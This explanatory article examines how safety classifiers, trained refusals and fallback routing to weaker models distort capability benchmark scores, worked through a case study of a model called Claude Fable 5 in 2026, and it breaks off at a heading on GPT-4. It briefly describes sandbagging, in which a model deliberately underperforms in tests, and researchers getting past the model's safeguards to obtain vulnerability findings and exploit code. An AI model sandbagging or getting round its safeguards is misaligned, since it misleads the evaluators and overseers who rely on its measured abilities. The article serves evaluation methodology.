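# Mistaking a blocked AI action for a missing ability in capability evaluation

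## What a capability score measures and what can block it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or practice hacking targets, and reports the share it completes. Developers use these scores to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, regulators ask for them, and forecasters extrapolate from them. Developers now put filters around their strongest models and train them to decline certain requests, and a task counts as failed if a filter stops it or the model declines it. A failed task is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than people who use the scores tend to assume.

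A model can score zero on a task because it lacks the knowledge or because a filter stopped its answer, and the score alone doesn't show which. RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, gives a model a list of a patient's clinical features and asks for the ten most likely diseases. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports RareBench results for Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. Fable 5 put the right disease first in 0.36% of the 1,122 cases, while two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in between 20.9% and 27.7%. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues also tracked refusals. In 1,115 cases, Fable 5's reply contained a refusal marker and no text, while the other three models refused none. Someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that Anthropic's strongest public model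 knew almost nothing about rare diseases.

Unstable output, ambiguous wording and faults in the software that reads the answer can also cause failures, according to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which warns against diagnosing a weakness from any single failed item. A large test tends to reduce the effect of these accidents, but not the effect of a policy filter, which repeatedly blocks the same kinds of task.

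A model's *underlying ability* is what it can do when it attempts the task and nothing stops it. Its *deployed performance* is what a user gets from the product, with every refusal, filter and reroute in force. A *policy layer* is anything that stops or alters an action for reasons of policy. A hospital choosing software needs to know the deployed performance. A developer asking what would happen if someone got around the safeguards needs to know the underlying ability, as does a forecaster estimating how fast the technology is advancing.

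### Ability as success when the model tries

The definition of underlying ability depends on the word "attempts". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) work out what that word could mean for a model. They start from the conditional analysis, an old idea that a person can do X if she would do X were she to try. For example, a pianist who declines an encore can still play, because she would play if she tried. They adapt this to say that a model can do X if there are some conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, a set of surrounding software) in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries.

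A language model may have no will, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to try. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, and they offer a test. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 23 + 34. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and should stay the same when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would fail the test, although 57 is correct. A refusal also fails, because the model gives the same apology whichever numbers are in the question. The evaluator then discards the outputs that were not attempts and measures how reliably the rest succeed. Harding and Sharadin caution that the evidence gets weaker as the model tries on fewer of the queries, so seven answers out of 1,122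 on RareBench are extremely weak evidence.

Harding and Sharadin treat content filters and trained refusals differently. They identify the model with its architecture and parameters (the numbers that training sets), and count filters among the conditions around it. A perfect filter therefore removes an ability from the product but leaves the model's own ability intact, or "masked" in their terms. A trained refusal is in the parameters themselves, but they argue that refusal training mostly changes how often a model attempts a task and barely changes how well it does when it tries. Part of their evidence is that cleverly worded prompts get around the training and a little further training undoes it.

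If refusal training worked perfectly, no prompt could ever get the model to attempt the task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the ability was gone. This is called the Lehrer-Chisholm objection, and Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, offers an account of why it is so powerful. Harding and Sharadin admit that it is a problem for their view. They suggest asking whether some *other* action is open to the model that would, if tried, result in the model doing the task.

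In practice, evaluators tell a blocked ability from a missing one through *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test with better prompts, better tools, more attempts or light retraining. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering brings it out and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. Some elicitation makes the model more likely to attempt a task, and some, such as a prompt to reason step by step, makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Developers also keep helpful-only versions, which are trained to comply with requests that the standard model is trained to decline.

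*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance by a model in a test. The developer's rules don't call for it, so it is not a policy layer, and it comes with no apology or marker. It also poses a problem for the test with the two numbers, because a model that worked out the right answer in order to avoid giving it would respond to changes in the question just as an honest one does. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone may not settle the best explanation of an output, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

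### The policy layers and the traces they leave

A request to a commercial model can meet five layers between the user's message and the final answer. Each leaves a different trace in the transcript, the full record of one attempt at a task, provided that the harness keeps it. (The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, runs it through a task and records what happens.)

An **input classifier** is a separate filter that reads the request and may stop it before the model writes anything. This is called a classifier block, and it happens regardless of what the model would have done. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns an ordinary successful response with no text, no output tokens, and a "stop reason" (the field that records why the output ended) of "refusal". The response usually also includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but this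 can be blank. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring that looks only for errors will miss these blocks, because the response counts as a success. In a batch job, blocked requests are returned among the successes.

**Trained refusal.** The model itself may decline a request that reaches it, wholly or in part, and the only trace may be the wording of its reply. Anthropic's documentation is not quite consistent about how these refusals are reported. *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as standard text responses. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers from the model's launch day, says that model refusals and classifier blocks both carry the "refusal" stop reason, and that the category identifies the classifier. An evaluator who logs only the stop reason or only the category could easily attribute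 a case to the wrong cause.

**Tool permission.** When a model working as an agent asks to run a command, open a file or visit a site, other software allows or denies the request. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that software enforces the permission rules. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the software allows. An optional automatic mode adds a classifier that checks each action before it runs. A denial in that mode fires a "PermissionDenied" event, which a harness can log. A rule that removes a tool altogether is harder to spot afterwards because the model never makes a call that could be denied, so the evaluator has to check the configuration. Test software can also include a permission layer. Inspect, the harness of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets evaluators install "approvers", and UK AISI's *Tool Approval*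 describes how these approve, reject or escalate each call.

An output classifier can also block what the model writes. The stop reason is again "refusal", but the model may have produced some output first, which Anthropic tells customers to discard as incomplete. Okonkwo and colleagues saw both empty and partial responses when Fable 5 refused 305 questions on MedXpertQA Text, a specialist medical exam. Of those responses, 266 were empty, which is consistent with a block before the model had written anything. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the block had cut off.

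When a request is blocked, a fallback model, usually a weaker one, may answer it instead. For Fable 5 at launch, this was Claude Opus 4.8. The response includes the name of the model that answered, a marker shows where one model handed over to the other, and a usage record lists every attempt. After a fallback, Anthropic's system may send the conversation's next requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns have no marker because nothing blocked them, so only the usage record and the model's name show that the fallback model answered.

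Fallback also depends on how the evaluator writes the request. Okonkwo and colleagues logged 1,945 refused items across their eight tests and found Fable 5's name on every one. This puzzled them because Anthropic had described blocked queries as passing to Opus 4.8. Their calls probably did not ask for the fallback. In the launch-day guide, Bricken and colleagues point out that each call must ask for it and otherwise gets a refusal. Two laboratories could therefore test "Claude Fable 5" in the same week and record different results for the same blocked items, because only one received answers from Opus 4.8.

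### How a block comes to look like an inability

A blocked action is most often mistaken for a missing ability in ordinary scoring, when a grader finds no correct answer and enters a zero. UK AISI warns in *Fallbacks*, a page of the Inspect documentation, that a refused task typically scores zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Even researchers who look for refusals may leave the zeros in place. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents in security work, reports the number of refusals it detected on the hacking benchmark Cybench but still counts them as failures in the headline score.

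The wording of a refusal can also mislead, because models say "I can't" both when they lack the means and when they are obeying a rule. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts more than 8,600 refusals from public training data into 16 categories. These fall under two headings, things a model cannot do (it has no way to produce images, or the question is about events after its training) and things it should not do (the request is illegal, or would expose someone's private details). Even the paper's definitions on the "should not" side describe the model as "not being able to" carry out the instruction. Some requests belong under both headings. A text-only model asked for a graphic image would have to decline because of the content, and could not have produced the image anyway.

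Automatic detectors can also make the opposite error and count a real inability as a refusal. The rule in *Beyond Success Rate* flags a turn if the model writes something, calls no tool and uses a phrase of apology, inability or policy. A model that truthfully reported having no way to finish the task could trigger this rule.

A model can also refuse by giving a thin answer. Von Recum and colleagues count partial refusals as refusals, and they describe a "soft" kind in which the model gently offers something else without saying no. If a model is asked for a full laboratory protocol and gives four paragraphs of general background, a grader with a marking scheme will probably give it a low mark for a poor answer. No stop reason flags this kind of refusal, and it need not contain a stock phrase. It is the hardest kind to detect automatically, because a weak model doing its best might have written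 the same four paragraphs.

Finally, an evaluator can mistake which model answered. If a weaker fallback model serves the request and the evaluator files the result under the model originally requested, the stronger model gets the weaker model's score. Bricken and colleagues warn that analytics kept this way will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. The answer may look normal, since it is complete, on topic and perhaps even correct. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of tests for bias, notes that any evaluation that scores only the content of answers cannot detect routing.

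### The arithmetic of blocked tasks

Let N be the number of tasks in a test, B the number that a policy layer blocked, and C the number that the model itself solved. A task answered by a fallback model counts toward B, even if the answer is correct. These counts give two scores to report and a range around them.

If a model solves C of N tasks and is blocked on B others, its score is C/N when blocked tasks count as failures and C/(N−B) when they are excluded. Its underlying ability on the set lies between C/N, if it would have failed every blocked task, and (C+B)/N, if it would have solved them all. With N = 100, B = 40 and C = 45, the two scores are 45% and 75%, and the underlying ability is somewhere from 45% to 85%. The range is always B/N wide, here 40 percentage points, so the share of blocked tasks also measures how much uncertainty about the model's ability remains after the test.

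The table adds three of the tests that Okonkwo and colleagues ran on Fable 5. PubMedQA contains questions about research abstracts, and MedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A RareBench item counts as solved if the model listed the correct disease first. The counts of solved items are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Test | N | B | C | C/N | C/(N−B) | Range for underlying ability |
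|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 40 | 45 | 45% | 75% | 45% to 85% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 200 | 650 | 65.0% | 81.3% | 65.0% to 85.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 222 | 1,015 | 79.7% | 96.6% | 79.7% to 97.2% |
| RareBench | 1,122 | 1,115 | 4 | 0.4% | 57% | 0.4% to 99.7% |

On PubMedQA, the other three models scored between 71.7% and 76.6%. Fable 5 ranks last if blocked answers count as failures and first if they are excluded, and its range of possible scores is consistent with both rankings. The RareBench row provides almost no information about ability. Okonkwo and colleagues retried the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt, and Fable 5 answered 104 of them, ranking the correct disease first in 39.4% of those. That looks impressive next to the other models' results, but they note that the 104 cases are a self-selected group. Even with these answers included, Fable 5's possible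 score ranges from roughly 4% to 94%.

Which score is right depends on the question. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) explains that scoring refusals as zero measures the model as deployed, while leaving them out measures the model when it complies. When a fallback model handles blocked tasks, C/N understates deployed performance too. If Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 40 blocked tasks in the worked example, users would get 65 correct answers out of 100, but 65% would not be either model's own score. There is no common convention for scoring refusals. The paper adapted tests from seven academic studies of persuasion, five of which do not mention refusals. The choice affects rankings. When the paper's nine tests were run on the same fifteen models, Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another, and scoring refusals as zero lowered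 the agreement between the tests by about a quarter.

The range is wrong if the counts behind it are wrong. If 10 of the 15 apparent failures in the worked example were soft refusals that the detector missed, B is 50, the score on attempted tasks rises to 90%, and the top of the range rises to 95%. If a fallback model produced 5 of the 45 correct answers, C is 40, B is 45, and the bottom of the range drops to 40%. With poor elicitation or sandbagging, the true figure can be above the top of the range, because both produce failures that look like real attempts.

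The score on the unblocked tasks, C/(N−B), can replace the range only if the blocked tasks are no harder or easier for the model than the rest. If the model would have solved a share p of the blocked tasks had nothing stopped it, its underlying ability is (C + pB)/N. In the worked example, C/(N−B) is 75%. If the filter mostly caught hard tasks and p were 50%, the underlying ability would be 65%. If it mostly caught easy tasks and p were 95%, the underlying ability would be 83%. Filters select by subject, so there is little reason to expect the blocked tasks to be a random sample. On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions that Fable 5 refused came from the basic-science part of the exam, against 45.1% of those it answered. The same problem affects comparisons between models. Fable 5's 81.3% on PubMedQA covers the 800 questions it answered, while the other models' scores cover all 1,000. A fair comparison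 would score every model on the same 800.

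## Scoring refused and rerouted answers: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners that defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks, the two have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and frontier AI development. Users could not at first see the limits on frontier AI development. Anthropic wanted to launch quickly, so it prioritized robustness and coverage and left improving precision for later. Harmless work was therefore likely to trigger the classifiers fairly often.

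Flagged requests were handled differently in the apps, the API and Claude Code. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, they went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the app told the user which model had answered. The API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model, returned a refusal with a stated category unless the call had asked for the fallback. Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, its survey of the independent tests, that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer itself. Evaluators who used Claude Code therefore had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

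Anthropic could run both versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so its results show most clearly how much the classifiers lowered scores. Its published scores for Fable 5 include the answers that Opus 4.8 supplied. The classifiers made little difference on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, where Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. A classifier stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

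Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do. If that were exactly true, Fable 5 would have scored 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9% on Terminal-Bench. It scored 2.6 points less. With a few hundred trials per model, chance could explain the gap. Alternatively, the blocked tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or taking over a half-finished task may be harder than starting from scratch.

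### What the independent testers did with blocked tasks

Mythos 5 was not on public sale, so most outside testers had only Fable 5 and had to decide how to score blocked tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models and had access before the launch, gave full credit for fallback answers. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with a score of 64.9, about five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fallback occurred in roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

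A blended score slightly understates the stronger model's lead, because the rerouted tasks compare Opus 4.8 with itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* used the index to judge value for money, and put the gain over Opus 4.8 at 5.7%, or about 3.5 points. If every task had equal weight and 8% of them contributed nothing to the difference, the gain on the other 92% was about 3.8 points. This correction is small, and it doesn't apply to customers who use the fallback, because they will get the reroutes too.

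Blending the two models' results is a bigger problem when someone wants to estimate Fable 5's own ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. The score doesn't show how many of those Opus 4.8 got right. If it got them all right, Fable 5 earned only 44 of the 53 points, and without the classifiers it might have earned no more. If Opus 4.8 got them all wrong, Fable 5 earned all 53 and might have earned another 9. Fable 5's own accuracy is therefore between 44% and 62%, a range twice as wide as it would be if Artificial Analysis had published how many questions Fable 5 itself answered correctly.

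Another independent tester, Vals AI, explains in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the API refused biology and cybersecurity questions so often that the company ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI also calculated scores with every refusal counted as a failure. This barely changed Fable 5's score on the company's overall index, which fell from 75.15% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

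The two GPQA scores give a rough range for Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. Of the test's 198 questions, Fable 5 got 110 right by itself (55.56%), and the two models together got about 185 right (93.18%). Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 75 correct answers, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 75 questions. They can't have blocked more than 88, since Fable 5 correctly answered the other 110. Fable 5 therefore answered between 110 and 123 questions and got 89% to 100% of them right.

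Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the same 198 questions, so 55.56% is far too low an estimate of what the shared weights can do. The blended score of 93.18% is within a point of Mythos 5's, but mostly because Opus 4.8 is also very good at this exam and got at least about 85% of the blocked questions right. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated and plans to stop reporting it. The blended score would have been further off on a test where the two models' scores were further apart.

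Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks that a group at UC Berkeley co-leads, separated the tasks by which model did them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, with a composite of 22.0%. It also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which is inconsistent with the other figures. If 35% of tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, the composite would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted, and rounding could change that by a couple of points at most.

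The 35% might count every task in which a classifier triggered at any point, and the 17.6% might use a narrower definition, or the composite might not be a simple average. The article doesn't define its terms closely enough to tell. The comparison on the unaided tasks is more useful and doesn't depend on the 35%. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. This comparison covers only tasks in which no classifier triggered.

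*Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, by Nicolas Fortuin and Baptiste Fernandez (2026) of the software company Tessl, compares the two models on everyday jobs for coding agents. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 completed, and Fortuin and Fernandez excluded these from the main result. On the 917 tasks that both models finished, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0.

Which model scores higher depends on that exclusion. If the 26 refusals counted as zeros, Fable 5's average over all 943 tasks would be 90.3. Opus 4.8 averaged 92 on the other tasks and would need to average only about 32 on those 26 to beat that. So Fable 5 was probably slightly better than Opus 4.8 at the tasks it accepted, but replacing Opus 4.8 with it would probably make a product with no fallback slightly worse. Fortuin and Fernandez disclose the exclusion and call it the most revealing part of the comparison. The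 refused tasks included a security review of a web application before its release, quality control on a gene-expression file, and a literature review about AI in drug discovery.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, gave Fable 5 no verified score. The foundation sends private tasks to the companies whose models it tests, and requires each company to agree to retain none of the data. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, so the foundation declined to run its verified tests. The missing score is therefore not evidence about the model's reasoning. Leaving the score blank did less harm than recording a zero would have, because a blank on a leaderboard doesn't look like a measurement.

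### When another model does most of the work

The blocked share varied widely by subject. Anthropic said fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On GDPval-AA, a test built from real office work, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) recorded fallback in 2% of tasks. On GPQA Diamond, the calculation above gives a figure between 38% and 44%.

Even within cybersecurity, the outcome seems to have depended a lot on the task. The security company Endor Labs asked Fable 5 to fix 200 vulnerabilities and found no refusals in the conversations. This is good evidence that the model did not stop work, but weaker evidence that Fable 5 did all of it, since some harnesses record a switch to Opus 4.8 outside the conversation. The wording of a task may matter too. In a coding benchmark from the Ruby on Rails (2026) project, Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a repair task phrased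 like a penetration tester's report. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the same report.

In ProgramBench, the extreme case, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The task involves no attack, but it resembles the reverse engineering that hackers do, so the cyber classifiers block it. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100%. Anthropic published results for Mythos 5 (84% to 93%, depending on how many sessions the model had) and Opus 4.8 (79% to 88%), but deliberately gave no separate score for Fable 5.

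Not reporting a ProgramBench score for Fable 5 was the right decision. With fallback, the score would have measured Opus 4.8. Counting blocks as failures would have given a zero to a model whose weights can solve most of the benchmark. Scoring only the unblocked tasks was impossible because every task was blocked.

For most tests the blocked share is lower and the mixture is harder to see. Vals AI's September results for Fable 5.1, reported in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), are the best worked example because they include the number of affected tasks. The run used two fallback models, Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5. On SRE Bench, a fallback model assisted with 195 of the 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% with those tasks graded normally and 10.69% with all of them counted as failures.

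Of the 262 tasks, 60 were solved (22.90%), including 28 that Fable 5.1 solved without help (10.69%). Those 28 came from the 67 tasks it attempted without a fallback model, a success rate of 42%. The fallback models finished, or helped to finish, another 32 of the 195 assisted tasks (16%). The table also shows two other results from Vals AI. The 267 attempts on Terminal-Bench are three attempts at each of its 89 tasks.

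| Test and model | Attempts | With fallback help | Score, fallback credited | Score, blocks as failures | Score, unaided tasks only | Range for underlying ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 198 | 75 to 88 | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89% to 100% | 55.6% to 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 267 | 23 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 79.0% to 87.6% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 262 | 195 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

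On Terminal-Bench, the three scores differ by less than eight points, so it makes little difference which one a reader picks. On SRE Bench, the highest score is nearly four times the lowest, though all three correctly describe the same run. On tasks like these, a customer with fallback switched on could expect a success rate of about 23%, compared with about 11% without fallback. When Fable 5.1 worked alone from start to finish, it succeeded 42% of the time.

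The 42% success rate is not a reliable estimate of the model's ability on SRE Bench as a whole. It comes from only 67 tasks, so chance alone could move it by about 12 points in either direction, and those are the tasks the classifiers didn't block rather than a random sample. The fallback models' success rate of 16% could mean that the blocked tasks were harder, that the fallback models were weaker, or both. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would be an inexpensive way to check. If it did about as badly on the 67 as on the other 195, the two groups are probably similar in difficulty and Fable 5.1 is much better than Opus 5. If it solved 40% of the 67, the classifiers had mostly blocked the hard tasks.

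A fallback answer may also be partly Fable 5's work. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when a classifier interrupts Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model receives the text written so far and continues from there. If the answer isn't streamed, the fallback model starts again without that text. So whether a harness streams answers affects how much of a fallback answer came from the stronger model.

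Blended scores also make progress over time harder to measure. Vals AI ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 as well. If a better fallback model had solved 20 more of the 195 assisted tasks on SRE Bench, the score listed for Fable 5.1 would have risen by 7.6 points without any change to Fable 5.1. A forecaster plotting successive scores could mistake this for an improvement in Anthropic's strongest model.

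### Which score to put first

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* divides the testers into those who wanted a "pure" evaluation of Fable 5 and those who wanted a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. It favors the practical evaluation, arguing that a score without the classifiers describes a version of the model that the public can't use, and that developers care about how much of the model's ability they can actually use. It concedes that practical scores have a weakness, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. Anthropic did so in July, when it brought Fable 5 back with a stricter filter.

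The practical case for blended scores is strong on a leaderboard that people use to choose products, because scores that left out the effects of refusals and rerouting would mislead them. Blended scores also match Anthropic's apps, where the fallback is automatic.

However, what users receive depends on how they access the model and what they ask about. App users get the fallback answer. API customers who haven't asked for fallback get a refusal, so for them the score that counts blocks as failures is the relevant one, and the blended score is too high. Most of Anthropic's customers seldom meet a block, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. An index with an 8% fallback rate therefore greatly understates how often Opus 4.8 will answer a biologist's questions and overstates how often it will answer an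 office worker's.

For those who want to score the model, the problem is that neither the blended score nor the score that counts blocks as failures measures the model alone. People usually take a benchmark result as a fact about the model named beside it, and use it in arguments about how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous the next model might be. Anthropic did measure the same weights, under the name Mythos 5, and published the results, so *Claude's Benchmark Problems* goes too far in concluding that the safeguards made direct measurement of Fable 5's capabilities impossible. But most independent testers could not check those results, and had to rely on the developer for the figure that matters most in judging risk.

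The score on unaided tasks is the closest to an independent measurement of the model, but the classifiers determine which tasks are unaided. The measurement is therefore weakest in biology and cybersecurity, where the classifiers block the most and where it is most important to know the model's underlying ability.

On balance, the blended score is a reasonable headline for a buyers' leaderboard if the listing names the fallback model and states how often it answered. It is a poor basis for a capability forecast. Publishing the number of tasks attempted, blocked, solved by the model alone and solved with help is more important. Readers can calculate whichever score they need from those four counts, as they can for SRE Bench, but not from 64.9 and "about 8%".

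Reporting has improved somewhat since June. Artificial Analysis still includes fallback models' answers in its scores, but it now puts "Default Fallback" beside the model's name in its listings for Fable 5.1. With this default setting, Anthropic chooses the fallback model based on the category of the block. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. A single score can therefore combine answers from several models with some refusals.

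The published fallback rates are also not always comparable. Artificial Analysis's June figure of 8% was a share of tasks, while its September figure for Fable 5.1, about 4%, was the share of output tokens (the small units of text that a model writes) produced by fallback models. The two figures therefore do not show that fallbacks became half as common. Long agent tasks use far more tokens than short science questions, so if most of the blocks still fell on science questions, the share of tasks could have stayed the same.

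Other leaderboards give less detail. Snorkel AI, which runs several benchmarks of professional work, lists one entry as "Fable 5.1 (Claude Code)". That label identifies the harness, but only readers who know how Claude Code handles flagged requests would suspect that a second model might have contributed.

The same problem affects Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share one underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A first-place result for "Fable 5.2" can therefore still include answers from another model, and readers can tell whether it does only from the tester's notes on fallback.

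## A stricter filter taken for a weaker model: Fable 5 in July 2026

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch and brought it back on July 1, 2026, with a broader cybersecurity classifier. Its score on one software engineering test then fell by about 10 points. The product had become worse at debugging, but the model itself was probably unchanged. The lower score could easily have been taken as evidence that Anthropic had weakened the model.

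On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

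Anthropic warned that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Programmers ask for much the same thing when looking for a bug, so it is fairly clear why the classifier would flag some of their requests.

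Some of these false alarms were deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and the margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic later listed what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't stop. It classed debugging, secure coding and log analysis as benign uses, and said that any blocks there were likely to be false positives.

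Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, so 9to5Google's *Claude Fable 5 is making a dramatic return with ‘extraordinarily strong’ safeguards* suggested that the returning model "might just be Opus 4.8 in a mask".

### Test scores before and after the return

Mercor, which runs the APEX tests of professional work, tested Fable 5 at its launch in June and again after its return. The company's software engineering test, APEX-SWE, includes integration tasks, which involve building and connecting systems, and observability tasks, which involve finding a fault from the logs and other data a running system produces. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 solved 54.8% of tasks on its first attempt, roughly 10 points fewer than in June. Integration fell from 61.33% to 59.33% and observability from 69.67% to 50.33%, so observability accounts for about nine-tenths of the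 overall drop.

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 300, so each category probably had 300 attempts. With 300 attempts, chance could easily produce a 2-point difference but would be very unlikely to produce a 19-point one. On APEX-Agents, which tests professional-services work rather than coding, Fable 5 scored 43.6% in June and 43.3% in July.

The table shows the scores, alongside Opus 4.8's where they can be worked out from Mercor's reports. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 26 points on observability. Given that lead and its overall score of 45.3%, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 47% on integration.

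| Test | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, July | Change in points | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 | about 44% |
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 | about 47% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 | not known |

### Why the pattern points to the filter

The large losses were in finding faults in software, where Anthropic had said the new classifier would cause more false alarms. Scores hardly changed on APEX-Agents or on building and connecting systems. If Anthropic had made the model weaker in general, for example by compressing it to save computing power, scores should have fallen on most kinds of difficult work, probably including APEX-Agents, where each run takes about 14 steps and more than a million tokens.

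Mercor didn't publish the number of rerouted tasks, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how often the filter intervened, assuming the rerouted tasks were about as hard for both models as the others. If Mercor gave credit for Opus 4.8's answers, rerouting every observability task would lower Fable 5's score by the full 26-point gap between the models, so a fall of 19.3 points implies that about 74% of them were rerouted. The same calculation gives about 14% for integration. If Mercor scored blocked tasks as zero, the shares would be 28% and 3%. Either way, the filter would have caught observability tasks at least five times as often as integration tasks.

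Mercor identified the new classifier as the biggest change but also wrote that the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis". That wording is misleading if the filter sent most of the diagnostic work to a different model, because a reader who saw only that sentence could conclude that Fable 5 had become worse at debugging.

The pattern of scores doesn't completely rule out a change to the model. Anthropic could have retrained Fable 5 to avoid anything resembling vulnerability research, which might have hurt debugging without affecting other work. But the only technical change Anthropic describes is the new classifier. The best check would be to compare June and July scores only on the tasks that Fable 5 finished by itself both times. If those scores were the same, a weaker model would explain little of the overall difference between the two months.

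Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported on July 7 that Fable 5 led a software engineering test that also scores the quality of a solution's design, with 29.1% against 25.0% for Opus 4.8. Ehrenberg doesn't say whether the runs came before or after the new classifier, so the result can't show what effect the classifier had.

The "mask" theory is correct for an individual rerouted request, because Opus 4.8 did answer it. As a description of the whole product, it doesn't fit Mercor's results, in which Fable 5 scored 9.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on APEX-SWE even with the stricter filter.

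### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

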